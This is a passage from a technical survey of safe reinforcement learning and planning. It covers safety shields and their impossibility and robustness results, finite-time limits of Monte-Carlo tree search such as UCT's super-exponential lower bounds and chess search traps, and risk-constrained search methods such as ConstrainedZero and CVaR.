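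An agent trained with a shield may depend on it, so the shield has to stay on after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained shielded agents on a two-player version of the game Snake and then removed the shields. In most experiments, the agents then behaved less safely than agents trained without a shield, even when they had received a penalty for each blocked action during training. An agent that never executes a fatal move has little chance to learn how bad such a move is.

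### Why no shield can be both safe and unobtrusive

Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. For a threshold of zero, the absolute shield does both. Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can do both. This is true even though their shields receive the whole history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent made its earlier choices. A shield also receives the distribution the agent now proposes, and it returns the distribution to execute.

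In one example, ν = ½ and a lift carries a robot to a left or a right platform, each with probability ½. On either platform, the robot can stay, which is safe, or step off, which is fatal. The five states are the start, the two platforms, a safe end and the bad state.

| On the left platform | On the right platform | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Stay | 0 |
| Step off | Stay | ½ |
| Stay | Step off | ½ |
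| Step off | Step off | 1 |

If a shield never interferes with a safe policy, it must let the robot step off on the left under the second-row policy and on the right under the third-row policy, because both policies are safe. Under the policy in the last row, a robot on the left platform has the same history and proposes the same action as under the second-row policy. The shield receives the same input, so it must again let the robot step off. The same reasoning applies on the right platform, using the third-row policy. The robot therefore reaches the bad state with probability 1, so the shield does not make every policy safe.

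The argument works for any other threshold ν if the first step can also end the run. The first step then leads directly to the bad state with probability ν − x, to each platform with probability x, and otherwise to the safe end, where x is positive and no larger than either ν or 1 − ν. Stepping off on only one platform gives a risk of exactly ν, and stepping off on both gives ν + x.

The threshold again applies to the whole tree of possible runs, but the shield receives only one path. Whether the robot may step off on the left depends on what it would have done on the right, which it never reaches in this run. A better model or a faster computer can't help, because the shield lacks information about the agent's policy.

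The agent could supply that information itself. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a risk budget and makes it assign a budget to each possible next state whenever it acts. The average over those states must not exceed the current budget. In the lift example, the budget starts at ½. A policy that steps off only on the left assigns 1 to the left platform and 0 to the right, which averages ½. A policy that steps off on both would need to assign 1 to each, which averages 1, so the shield blocks it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that their shield permits all safe policies and no unsafe ones. This is compatible with the impossibility theorem because the agent must set the budgets for both platforms before the lift moves. The drawback is that the agent must choose budgets as well as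 actions.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield that receives only the agent's actions has to assume something about the paths not taken. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions there, and the pessimistic shield assumes the riskiest. Let d_k be the distribution that the agent chooses in state s_k, and let Pr(h_k) be the probability of the path up to that point. Q_min(s, d) and Q_max(s, d) are the lowest and highest achievable risks after a choice drawn from d. The optimistic shield permits a choice as long as the extra risk taken along the path fits within the budget:

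$$\sum_{k}\Pr(h_k)\,\big[Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)-V_{\min}(s_k)\big]\;\le\;\nu-V_{\min}(s_0).$$

The pessimistic shield permits choices beyond the safest ones only once the path has removed enough of the worst-case risk:

$$\sum_{k}\Pr(h_k)\,\big[V_{\max}(s_k)-Q_{\max}(s_k,d_k)\big]\;\ge\;V_{\max}(s_0)-\nu.$$

Return to the three buildings with ν = 0.2, and let the drone toss a fair coin to decide whether to cut the first corner. The lowest achievable risk after cutting it is 0.19, and after going around it is 0.1. The extra risk is therefore

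$$0.5\times0.19+0.5\times0.1-0.1=0.045,$$

which is within the budget of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield permits the coin toss. For the pessimistic shield, the highest achievable risk is 0.271 after cutting the corner and 0.19 after going around. The toss removes

$$0.271-(0.5\times0.271+0.5\times0.19)=0.0405$$

of the worst-case risk, less than the required 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, and the shield blocks it.

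Extending the example to the second building shows how each shield falls short. Suppose the drone always cuts the second corner. The optimistic shield's sum rises to 0.0855 if the drone also cut the first corner, and to 0.09 if it went around. Both sums are below 0.1, so the shield never interferes, yet the drone's overall risk is 0.2305. Each path stays within the budget, but together they exceed it. The pessimistic shield makes the drone go around the first building, which lowers the highest achievable risk to 0.19, and then permits either route at the second. It is safe for every policy, but it also blocks a drone that cuts only the first corner, even though that drone's risk of 0.19 was acceptable.

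Saturated shields lie between these two. A saturated shield is safe for every policy, and it can't permit another policy without losing that property. In the lift example, one saturated shield lets the robot step off only on the left, and another only on the right. A third kind permits stepping off with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. None of them is best for every agent, so someone has to decide in advance where the agent may take risks.

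Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly. Instead, they approach one step by step, starting from a shield that permits only the safest actions. Their program goes through a log of situations and choices, and permits each logged choice if even the worst policy allowed by the enlarged shield would meet the threshold. The order of the log matters because permitting early choices can use up the allowed risk before the program reaches more useful ones.

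The program can also build the shield while the agent is running, but it may update the shield only between episodes. Suppose that it updated the shield during an episode in the lift example. When the robot proposes to step off the left platform, the program calculates that permitting this would give a risk of ½, and permits it. In an episode that leads to the right platform, the program starts from the same original shield and reaches the same answer. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but the robot falls every time. Keeping the shield fixed throughout each episode avoids this, because the same rules then cover both platforms.

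### How the shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem. They combined each with three agents and three thresholds, for 36 cases in total. In all four models some policy has zero risk, so V_min is zero at the start and the δ-shield permits no risky action. They therefore also tested an additive version, which limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. The table gives the results for a reward-seeking agent on the smaller drone grid, with a threshold of 0.2.

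| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Absolute | 0 | 21% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.240 | almost 100% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | almost 100% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built while running | 0.160 | 54% |

The values for the pessimistic shield, the optimistic shield and the shield built while running are estimates from simulations. The additive δ-shield let the risk exceed the threshold in 12 of the 36 cases. In the power-management problem, it left an agent's risk at 0.479 when the threshold was 0.05, while the shield built from a log reduced it to 0.050 and still permitted 85% of actions. The pessimistic shield was hardly more permissive than the absolute one in any of the cases, so its theoretical advantage had little practical value here.

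The constructed shields also blocked actions by agents that needed no shield. A cautious agent on the smaller drone grid had a risk of only 0.014, far below a threshold of 0.2, yet the shield built from a log permitted just 86% of its actions. Some saturated shield permits everything this agent does, so the impossibility theorem doesn't make this blocking unavoidable. It probably happens because even a log of a million steps contains only some of the histories the agent can produce. A shield that ignores history needs less data, but on the same grid and at the same threshold it permitted only 24% of the reward-seeking agent's actions.

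Speed wasn't a serious obstacle. The slowest shield, which was built at run time, handled about 700 decisions per second, compared with 2,700 for the absolute shield on the same grid. But the largest model had only about 87,000 states, and every shield had the exact transition probabilities.

### When the model is wrong

Every guarantee in this section applies to the model. Könighofer and colleagues warn that if the model wrongly treats a state as harmless, the shield won't keep the agent out of it. Small errors in the probabilities also matter, because they accumulate. Suppose the model gives each step a risk of 0.1%, but the real figure is 0.2%. Over 100 steps, the shield calculates a total risk of 9.5%, just within a threshold of 10%, but the real risk is 18%.

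An absolute shield is less exposed to this problem because building one requires knowing which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. For probabilistic shields, the usual fix is to replace each estimated probability with a range. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample transitions, compute a set of probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, and build the shield for the worst case in that set. The real risk then stays below the threshold with the same confidence. In their experiments, these shields kept agents safe in environments with unknown probabilities, and the agents' rewards improved as the number of samples grew. A shield built on single estimates sometimes let the risk exceed the threshold.

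That method needs data before the shield can start. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data during training and recompute the shield as the ranges narrow. Suppose the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and permits it. Blocking the action is safer, but it may stop the agent from ever collecting the data that would narrow the range. Permitting it lets the agent collect that data, though the risk may turn out to be above the limit.

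Estimating a failure rate can take a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 265 trials with an observed failure rate of 20% put the true rate between 10% and 30% with 99% confidence. Narrowing the range to between 19% and 21% takes about 26,500 trials, of which some 5,300 fail. If that many real failures are unacceptable, the data must come from a simulator, and the guarantee then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

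To keep the computation manageable, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues also does not count the risks that the agent has already taken. Even with perfect estimates, it can therefore permit a series of small risks that together exceed the threshold, like the shortcuts past the first two buildings. It also requires a complete list of which states can follow which. If a drone's model has no state for a newly built crane, collecting more data about the wind won't fix the omission.

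## What Monte-Carlo tree search is guaranteed to find

A shield computes risks over every state reachable within its horizon, which soon becomes infeasible as the horizon grows. Monte-Carlo tree search (MCTS) needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state and a reward. The best-known theorem about MCTS is that the probability of choosing a suboptimal action falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. The theory offers much less on how fast it falls, which matters when a planner has only one second to choose.

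### One iteration of the search

MCTS builds a tree with the current state at its root. Every node stores the number of simulations that have passed through it and their average reward. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, divide each iteration into four stages:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the planner picks one action after another until it leaves the part of the tree built so far.
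2. Expansion: it adds the new state to the tree.
3. Simulation: from there it continues with a simple policy, such as random moves, up to the horizon.
4. Update: it adds the resulting reward to the averages of all the nodes on the path and increases their visit counts.

When time runs out, the planner executes the root action with the highest average or, in some programs, the most visits.

The selection stage has to divide simulations between actions that look good and actions that it has rarely tried. Statisticians study this problem as the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. A standard solution, UCB1, picks the machine i with the highest value of

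$$\bar X_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s_i}},$$

where X̄ᵢ is the average payout of machine i so far, sᵢ is the number of times it has been played, and t is the total number of plays. Suppose that a planner has tried "east" 80 times with an average of 0.75 and "north" 20 times with an average of 0.60. The bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68, so the next simulation goes north.

Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced UCT in 2006 by applying this rule at every node of the tree. In state s, the planner selects the action with the highest value of

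$$\hat Q(s,a)+2C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where Q̂(s, a) is the average reward after taking a in s, and N counts visits. The constant C_p sets the amount of exploration, and C_p = 1/√2 gives the UCB1 bonus.

### Convergence without a deadline

The theorem of Kocsis and Szepesvári applies to an MDP with a finite horizon D, a finite number of actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. It assumes a bonus multiplied by D and, for simplicity, a single best action. The probability of choosing any other action at the root then tends to zero as the number of simulations n grows. A companion result gives the rate for a single bandit whose payouts drift over time, which is how they model the root:

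$$\Pr(\text{suboptimal choice})\le C\,n^{-\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\rho}{2}\left(\frac{\Delta}{36}\right)^{2}.$$

Here Δ is the gap between the best action and the next best, and C and ρ are positive constants that the theorem does not specify. With Δ = 0.1 and, for illustration, ρ = 2, the exponent κ is 1/129,600, so halving the bound takes 2¹²⁹⁶⁰⁰ times as many simulations. Real searches may converge far faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

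In their experiments they did. On random game trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20, UCT found the correct move after a number of simulations that grew roughly as the square root of the number of leaves. Alpha-beta search, the classical method for chess, did about as well. (It computes the minimax value of a position, which is its value if both players choose their best moves, and skips branches that cannot change the result.)

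The proof also has a gap. UCB1's bonus comes from an inequality for independent samples, but in a tree, the rewards arriving at a node depend on choices the search makes further down, which in turn depend on earlier results. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) points out that the proof uses a lemma that requires conditional independence, which does not hold here. It adds that the step may be impossible to repair as stated, because even in ordinary bandits the regret of UCB1 has heavier tails than the proof allows.

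### A corridor with a reward at the end

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives a problem on which UCT takes extremely long to find the best action. It can be pictured as a robot moving along a corridor with D side doors. At each door, the robot can leave or go on. Leaving by the first door earns 1 − 1/D, and each later door earns 1/D less, so with 25 doors the rewards are 0.96, 0.92 and so on down to 0. Going on past the last door earns 1.

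Until a simulation reaches the end, going on always has a lower average reward than leaving at once. Only the exploration bonus can make the planner continue, and to reach the end it must do so at every door in the same simulation.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the original proofs, which contained an oversight for rewards between 0 and 1. Their first case is a variant of UCT that explores more, with the bonus √(√N(s)/N(s, a)). Let n_d be the number of simulations that have gone past at least d doors before the first one reaches the end, so that n₀ is the total. At each door, the bonus for going on must make up a difference in averages of at least 1/D, which gives

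$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{n_{d-1}}}{n_d}}\ \ge\ \frac1D\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad n_{d-1}\ge\left(\frac{n_d}{D^{2}}\right)^{2}.$$

The planner must also have left at each door at least as often as it went on, so n_{d−1} ≥ 2n_d. With 25 doors, the count starts at 1 beside the last door and doubles with each door closer to the start, reaching about a million after 20 doublings. From there the first inequality is stronger, and four more steps raise the count to 2.8 million, 20 million, 1 billion and 2.8 trillion. Together, the two inequalities give the following lower limits.

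| Depth | Leaves in a full binary tree | Simulations needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 25 | 34 million | 2.8 trillion |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸ |

A breadth-first search, which works through the whole tree level by level, needs about as many steps as there are leaves. Orseau and Munos give 2¹⁰²⁴ for a depth of 25, but their formula reaches that figure only at depth 32. UCT's original bonus does even worse because its logarithm grows so slowly. The corresponding inequality is n_{d−1} ≥ exp(n_d/2D²), which at depth 16 already requires more than 10⁷⁵⁰⁰ simulations in a tree with 65,536 leaves.

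The result extends to AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). AlphaZero's bonus is c · P(a) · √N(s)/(N(s, a) + 1), where P(a) is the prior probability that a neural network assigns to the move before any search. With c = 4 and a depth of 20, the formula of Orseau and Munos gives at least 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or about 10⁷⁷, while AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second.

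This lower limit assumes a uniform prior, which gives each action probability ½. A trained network that favored going on could lead the search straight to the end. The limit also assumes that ties go to the door, that values are plain averages of the rewards, and that the search keeps revisiting routes whose outcome it already knows. A program that marked finished routes as exhausted would escape the limit, so Orseau and Munos suggest replacing each ending with an endless subtree.

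In this corridor, the mistake also loses little, since a robot that leaves by the first of 25 doors earns 0.96 instead of 1. But the problem is also hard when the loss is large. If every door's reward is halved, the same argument with 2D in place of D still gives a lower bound of 2⁸⁸ simulations at depth 32. If these rewards are the probabilities of surviving each route, the planner sends the robot through a door where it survives 48% of the time, although a route with no risk exists.

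Such corridors are unusual, because every step towards the goal has to look worse than stopping. Something similar happens when a chess player gives up several pieces for a checkmate that becomes visible only at the end. But the exact construction does not carry over to two-player games. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, note that a winning strategy in such a game must answer every reply by the opponent, so a won game has exponentially many winning endings rather than a single hidden one.

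### Shallow traps in chess

Search traps are a problem specific to two-player games. Before AlphaZero, MCTS had produced strong Go programs but weak chess programs, and *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) investigates why. It defines a level-k search trap as a position, reached by a player's own mistake, from which the opponent has a winning strategy of k moves. A minimax search to depth k + 1 from the position before the mistake always finds the trap.

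Such traps were common in chess. The researchers checked the positions reached after 47 moves in 200 grandmaster games, counting each player's turn as one move. About 12% of these positions contained a trap at level 5 or below. The figure was as high as 15% in games that a program played partly at random. The researchers considered such sudden losses very unlikely in Go, where the player with more territory wins.

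UCT was then allowed to examine as many positions as minimax needed. The table shows UCT's estimates for one board at each level, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss for the player to move. The correct value of every trap move is −1.

| Level of the trap | Estimate for the move UCT ranked best | Estimate for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
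| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move lower each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was tiny. More simulations helped little. When the search started inside the trap, even with ten times as many visits as minimax needed, the estimate stayed above −0.15 for most traps at level 5 or higher. The search mostly explored continuations much deeper than the win it had missed.

Averaging explains much of this. Suppose that a move allows 30 replies, of which one is a forced win for the opponent and the other 29 are worth +0.1 to the player who moved. If the search tries all the replies equally often, the average is (29 × 0.1 − 1)/30, or about +0.06, whereas the minimax value is −1. UCT eventually concentrates on the winning reply, because it chooses the opponent's moves by their value to the opponent. But if that reply wins only when followed by a sequence of exact moves, it looks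 ordinary until the search has found the rest of the sequence. Averaging is correct for random events such as gusts of wind, but not for an opponent who chooses the reply that is worst for the player.

More search can even make the choice worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated artificial games with a "critical rate", the probability that an alternative to a winning move loses. When the rate was 1, UCT chose the right move less often with 100,000 iterations than with 10, in every setting they tried. At a rate of 0.5, the effect almost vanished. The effect arises because good and bad moves lead to nearly the same proportion of won positions deep in the tree, so an average over many deep positions cannot distinguish them. In a sample of real chess positions, 40% to 50% had an estimated rate above 0.9, which makes the effect plausible in chess, but they tested UCT only on artificial games.

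### What learned evaluations changed

These traps no longer explain how well search programs play chess. In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none, though it examined only about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its neural network supplies the move prior and replaces the random playouts with an estimate of the outcome from each new position. A position inside a trap can therefore look bad as soon as the search reaches it.

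Silver and colleagues also suggest why averaging became an advantage. A neural network makes occasional large errors, and minimax carries the largest of them up to the root, while errors in an average tend to cancel. This is plausible, but it holds only if the errors are not all in the same direction. A network that evaluates a type of position wrongly may err in the same direction on every position below it.

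The search can also miss a move because the prior gives it too little probability. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) warns that this kind of search relies heavily on the network's move probabilities, which can have blind spots for critical moves. In *Impartial Games* (2022), Zhou and Riis examined Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on AlphaZero's design. In one position the network gave the wrong move a probability of 61%, but the search found a forced checkmate in two after 15 nodes. In another, the program searched more than a million nodes without finding White's forced checkmate in five. According to Zhou and Riis, an ordinary alpha-beta search would find it almost instantly.

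A puzzle in *Chess AI* (2021) comes closer to the corridor. The winning line gives up material in a position that already looks lost, and it pays off only at checkmate. Leela had not found it after 60 million nodes and did so only when given the first move. These were programs of 2020 and 2021, and each example is a single position, so they can't show how often such failures occur. They do show that a program can beat every human player and still miss a short forced win. (A later section covers opponents that search for such gaps deliberately.)

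### Bounds for a finite number of simulations

One way to repair UCT is to explore more. Coquelin and Munos proved that if the exploration bonus grows exponentially with the remaining depth, then with high probability the regret after n simulations is at most of the order of 2ᴰ√n. This bound rules out the extreme delays in the corridor, but the search now samples both actions at the root almost equally for a time exponential in D, even if every route through one of them earns 0 and every route through the other earns 1.

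In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification*, Kaufmann and Koolen summarize the tree below each root action as a confidence interval on that action's value, and they bound the number of samples needed to identify the best action. This bound is closer to what a planner with a deadline needs, but their method works on a game tree fully specified in advance.

Shah and colleagues keep the structure of UCT and replace the logarithm in the bonus with a power of the visit count. In its best case, the new bonus is proportional to N(s)^¼/N(s, a)^½. For a search of depth H with discount factor γ, they prove that

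$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_n(s)\big]-V^{*}(s)\Big|\ \le\ \gamma^{H}\varepsilon_0+O\big(n^{-1/2}\big),$$

where V̂ₙ(s) is the average reward at the root after n simulations and ε₀ is the largest error in the evaluations at the leaves. The theorem requires bounded rewards and transitions without chance. It bounds the error of the estimate averaged over many searches, while a single search may be further off.

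This bonus has the same powers as the variant that needs 2¹⁰²⁴ simulations at depth 32. The two results are compatible because the theorem multiplies the bonus by constants that depend on the depth, and the O(·) hides another constant. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but perhaps only after more simulations than anyone can run.

Kong and Indelman extend the method to POMDPs and bound the error of a single search. For a finite set of possible observations, each with at least some minimum probability, their theorem implies in its best case that

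$$\Pr\left(\big|\hat V_n-V^{*}\big|\ge \frac{z}{\sqrt n}\right)\le\frac{2\beta}{z^{\xi}}\qquad\text{for every } z\ge 1,$$

where β and ξ are constants that depend on the problem and the search. With β = ξ = 2, the values in their experiment, cutting the probability of a large error from 1% to one in a million makes the margin of error 100 times wider. By Hoeffding's inequality, independent samples would need a margin only about 1.7 times as wide. The bound is therefore least useful where safety demands very high confidence.

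For continuous observations, such as distances from a sensor, they group similar observations into cells and add a term to account for the information lost. They tested this on a small navigation problem with a horizon of three steps and 5,000 simulations. At 90% confidence, the value estimate was guaranteed to be within 2.02 of the true value. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true value can't exceed about 2.85, so when the estimate is near the middle of the range, the guarantee doesn't exclude any possible value. The planner did almost as well as a standard one without guarantees, with an average return of 6.04 over ten steps, compared with 6.09.

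Santos and colleagues prove convergence and concentration results for a search that estimates entropic risk instead of average reward, but these results also cover only how accurate the estimate is.

Even an exact value does not determine the probability of harm. Suppose an on-time delivery is worth 1, a late delivery is worth 0.9, and a fall is worth 0. A route that is always late has a value of 0.9, and so does a route that is on time 90% of the time and ends in a fall the other 10%.

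An engineer can avoid this ambiguity by giving a reward of 1 to runs that avoid every bad state and 0 to all others, which makes the value a probability of safety. But V* is the probability when every later choice is perfect, and a real planner searches again at each step and can make a new error each time. If its estimate for every action is within ε of the true value, each choice adds at most 2ε to the lowest achievable risk, and 100 choices add at most 200ε. Limiting this total to 1% requires an ε of at most 0.00005. If the error after n simulations is exactly 1/√n, that takes 400 million simulations for every action at every step, and none of these theorems guarantees that the constant multiplying 1/√n is as small as 1.

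## Putting safety constraints inside the search

With enough simulations, an ordinary search finds the action with the best average reward, but that action may sometimes end in disaster. Suppose the delivery robot can take one of three routes and gets no reward if it falls.

| Route | Reward without a fall | Chance of a fall | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1 | 5% | 0.950 |
| Ramp | 0.94 | 1% | 0.931 |
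| Detour | 0.90 | 0 | 0.900 |

An ordinary search chooses the bridge. An engineer can prevent this by removing dangerous branches from the tree, rejecting actions whose estimated risk is too high, or replacing the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight.

### Pruning by logic

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues guide the search with symbolic advice, a logical formula that is true of some paths and false of others. In Pac-Man, the formula says that Pac-Man never touches a ghost. When the search selects a branch, it considers an action a₀ only if the agent can still guarantee the formula afterwards. A solver checks this for the next k steps:

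$$\forall s_1\,\exists a_1\,\forall s_2\,\exists a_2\cdots\forall s_k:\ \text{the path } a_0s_1a_1s_2\cdots s_k \text{ satisfies the advice.}$$

In words, whatever state follows a₀, there is a next action such that, whatever state follows that action, there is another, and so on. An absolute shield checks this condition for every state in advance. The solver checks it only for the situations the search visits, so it can handle models too large for a shield.

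A fall is possible on both the bridge and the ramp, so the solver removes them and leaves only the detour. The search can't return the bridge, even if it runs only one simulation.

The program can also apply advice to the random playouts by sampling only paths that satisfy the formula. This excludes unlucky outcomes as well as bad choices. If the bridge were still in the tree, every simulated crossing would succeed, and the first estimates for the bridge would be 1 instead of 0.95. The error shrinks as the tree grows, because the search draws outcomes inside the tree with their true probabilities.

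Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that UCT with advice still converges to an optimal action if the advice for selecting branches meets two conditions. First, the agent must be able to enforce the advice through its own choices, whatever the environment does, without running out of permitted actions. Second, the pruned tree must still contain an optimal policy. The second condition fails here because the advice prunes the bridge, which has the best average, so the search converges to the best remaining route. If a fall earned −4 instead of 0, the averages would be 0.75, 0.89 and 0.90, and the condition would hold. The proof builds on Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof and has the same gap, but the pruning works whether or not the search converges.

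The researchers ran 100 games of Pac-Man for each setting, on the small and large grids mentioned earlier (about 10¹⁶ and 10²³ states).

| Games won | Small grid, random ghosts | Small grid, one ghost chasing | Large grid, random ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 17% | 11% | 1% |
| Advice on selection | 25% | 16% | not tested |
| Advice on playouts | 71% | 27% | not tested |
| Both | 85% | 33% | 95% |
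| Human players | 44% | 24% | not tested |

Using both kinds of advice made each move about three times slower. When the plain search got the same extra time, it won only 26% of games in the first setting.

Pac-Man still lost 15% of those games with both kinds of advice, and 66% with the chasing ghost. To save time, the solver checked safety only three steps ahead, and when no strategy could guarantee safety for those three steps, the search ran without pruning. Most of the improvement in the first setting came from advice on the playouts, which carry no guarantee. Advice on selection alone reduced losses only from 59% to 54%.

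### When the planner cannot see the state

A planner for a POMDP also has to allow for every state it might be in. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds a shield to POMCP, a form of MCTS that represents the agent's belief by a collection of sampled states called particles. The agent must reach its goal with probability one and enter a bad state with probability zero. Before planning starts, a solver computes "winning" sets of states. A set is winning if some policy meets both requirements even if the agent knows only that it is somewhere in the set.

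For example, suppose a robot may be in the second or third cell of a row, its moves sometimes overshoot by one cell, and the fifth cell holds an obstacle. The shield blocks a move east, however unlikely it is that the robot is in the third cell, because from there it could overshoot into the obstacle.

The planner can check only the action it is about to execute, or also check every action in its simulations. Checking only the executed action keeps that action safe, but the planner may estimate its value from simulated moves that the shield would later block. On one refueling task, checking everything raised the average return from 796 to 940. Across nine test problems, the unshielded planner averaged between 0.5 and 192 visits to unsafe states, and the shielded planners made none in ten runs of each problem. For three of the problems, the solver couldn't compute the winning sets for the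 whole model within an hour. Splitting the model into parts, such as rooms, made the computation feasible even with 1.2 million states, although the split can rule out some safe positions.

The probability of reaching a bad state is guaranteed to be zero only if the particles cover every possible state. With 10,000 independent particles, the number used at the start by Sheng and colleagues, a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is missing 37% of the time. The shield may then permit an action that is fatal in that state, a risk that Sheng and colleagues acknowledge.

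Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, build a shield from an expert's rules. The expert writes a template such as "move fast if the path is clear with probability at least x", and a solver chooses x so that the rule matches as many of the planner's past decisions as possible. The shield can catch decisions an expert would find odd, but there is no proof that following the rule is safe.

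### Limiting an estimated risk

The logical methods reject the ramp as well as the bridge, though a 1% risk may be acceptable. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian et al., 2024) lets the designer set a target failure probability Δ₀. Its planner resembles AlphaZero, but the neural network has an additional output that estimates the probability that the agent will eventually fail. The network learns this from complete runs. If a run ends in failure, every earlier step counts as an example of failure.

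During the search, the planner combines the probability p that an action fails at once with the estimated probability p′ of a later failure:

$$F=p+(1-p)\,p'.$$

The algorithm averages F over the simulations of each action and chooses only from actions whose average is within a limit. With a target of 2% and accurate estimates, it rejects the bridge and takes the ramp.

The limit itself changes during the search. Each time the planner updates an estimate F, it also updates a number Δ:

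$$\Delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta+\eta\,(e-\Delta_0)\big),\qquad e=1\text{ if }F>\Delta,\text{ otherwise }0 .$$

Here η is a step size, and "clip" keeps Δ between the lowest and highest estimates among the actions tried so far. The planner uses the larger of Δ and Δ₀ as the limit.

Suppose η = 0.1 and the network first estimates the risk of the bridge at 1%, so the search may try it. Simulations then raise the estimate to 5%. This exceeds the limit of 2%, so Δ rises by 9.8 percentage points. The algorithm clips it to 5%, and the bridge stays available. The next update lowers Δ by 0.2 points, which excludes the bridge, and another 14 updates bring the limit back to 2%. A search that ran out of time just after the rise could return the bridge. If the bridge were the only route open, clipping would keep it available at any target, so the robot would always have an action.

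In 100 runs each of a localization task, an aircraft collision-avoidance task and a carbon-storage task, the planner failed in 1%, 0% and 5% of runs, against targets of 1%, 1% and 5%. With a fixed limit, it failed in 66%, 3% and 69%, possibly because the selection rule scores all actions zero when none meets the limit, and so can't rank them. Without the neural network, the search failed in 1%, 32% and 100% of runs, so training provided much of the safety.

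An estimated probability gives a weaker guarantee than a computed one. A model checker accounts for every outcome in its model, whereas the network learns only from failures that happened in training. Its estimates may be least accurate in situations that training rarely reached. The adaptive rule doesn't correct such errors. Apart from clipping, the rule holds Δ steady when a fraction Δ₀ of the estimates exceed it, and that fraction doesn't measure how often the agent crashes. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may cause deviations from the target. And 100 runs can't confirm a target of 1%, because a policy with a true failure rate of 4% would have at most one failure about 9% of the time.

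### Giving bad outcomes more weight

A search can also keep all its branches and rank them by a measure of risk. The table applies two such measures to the three routes. Entropic risk is computed from the cost, which is 1 minus the reward, so lower is better. The other rows give the CVaR, the average reward over the worst fraction of outcomes, so higher is better.

| Measure | Bridge | Ramp | Detour | Best |
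|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic risk, β = 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.100 | Bridge |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.100 | Ramp |
| Entropic risk, β = 5 | 0.425 | 0.207 | 0.100 | Detour |
| Worst half of outcomes | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.900 | Ramp |
| Worst tenth of outcomes | 0.500 | 0.846 | 0.900 | Detour |

Neither measure limits the probability of a fall. The engineer has to find a setting that happens to exclude the bridge.

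Santos and colleagues tested entropic-risk search on a robot packing groceries. Over 500 episodes, the number of crushed or spilled items fell from 40 at β = 1 to 7 at β = 25. However, a higher β, which makes the search more cautious, also requires more simulations. Their bound on the average error for a single choice is proportional to exp(2βR)/√n, where n is the number of simulations and R is the largest possible cost. With R = 1, raising β from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of simulations needed for the same bound by about nine million.

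*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that stores a distribution of results for each action, rather than only an average, and ranks actions by CVaR. The average error of its value estimate shrinks like 1/√n, apart from an error that remains if the program stores the distribution only approximately. But the search targets a nested CVaR, which applies the measure again at every step and can differ greatly from the CVaR of the whole run. Suppose the robot must cross two bridges, each with a 5% risk of falling, to earn a reward of 1, and earns 0 if it falls. For the worst tenth of outcomes, the nested value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Over whole runs, the robot falls 9.75% of the time, so the worst tenth averages only 0.025. The nested measure is more lenient here, but in other problems it is stricter.

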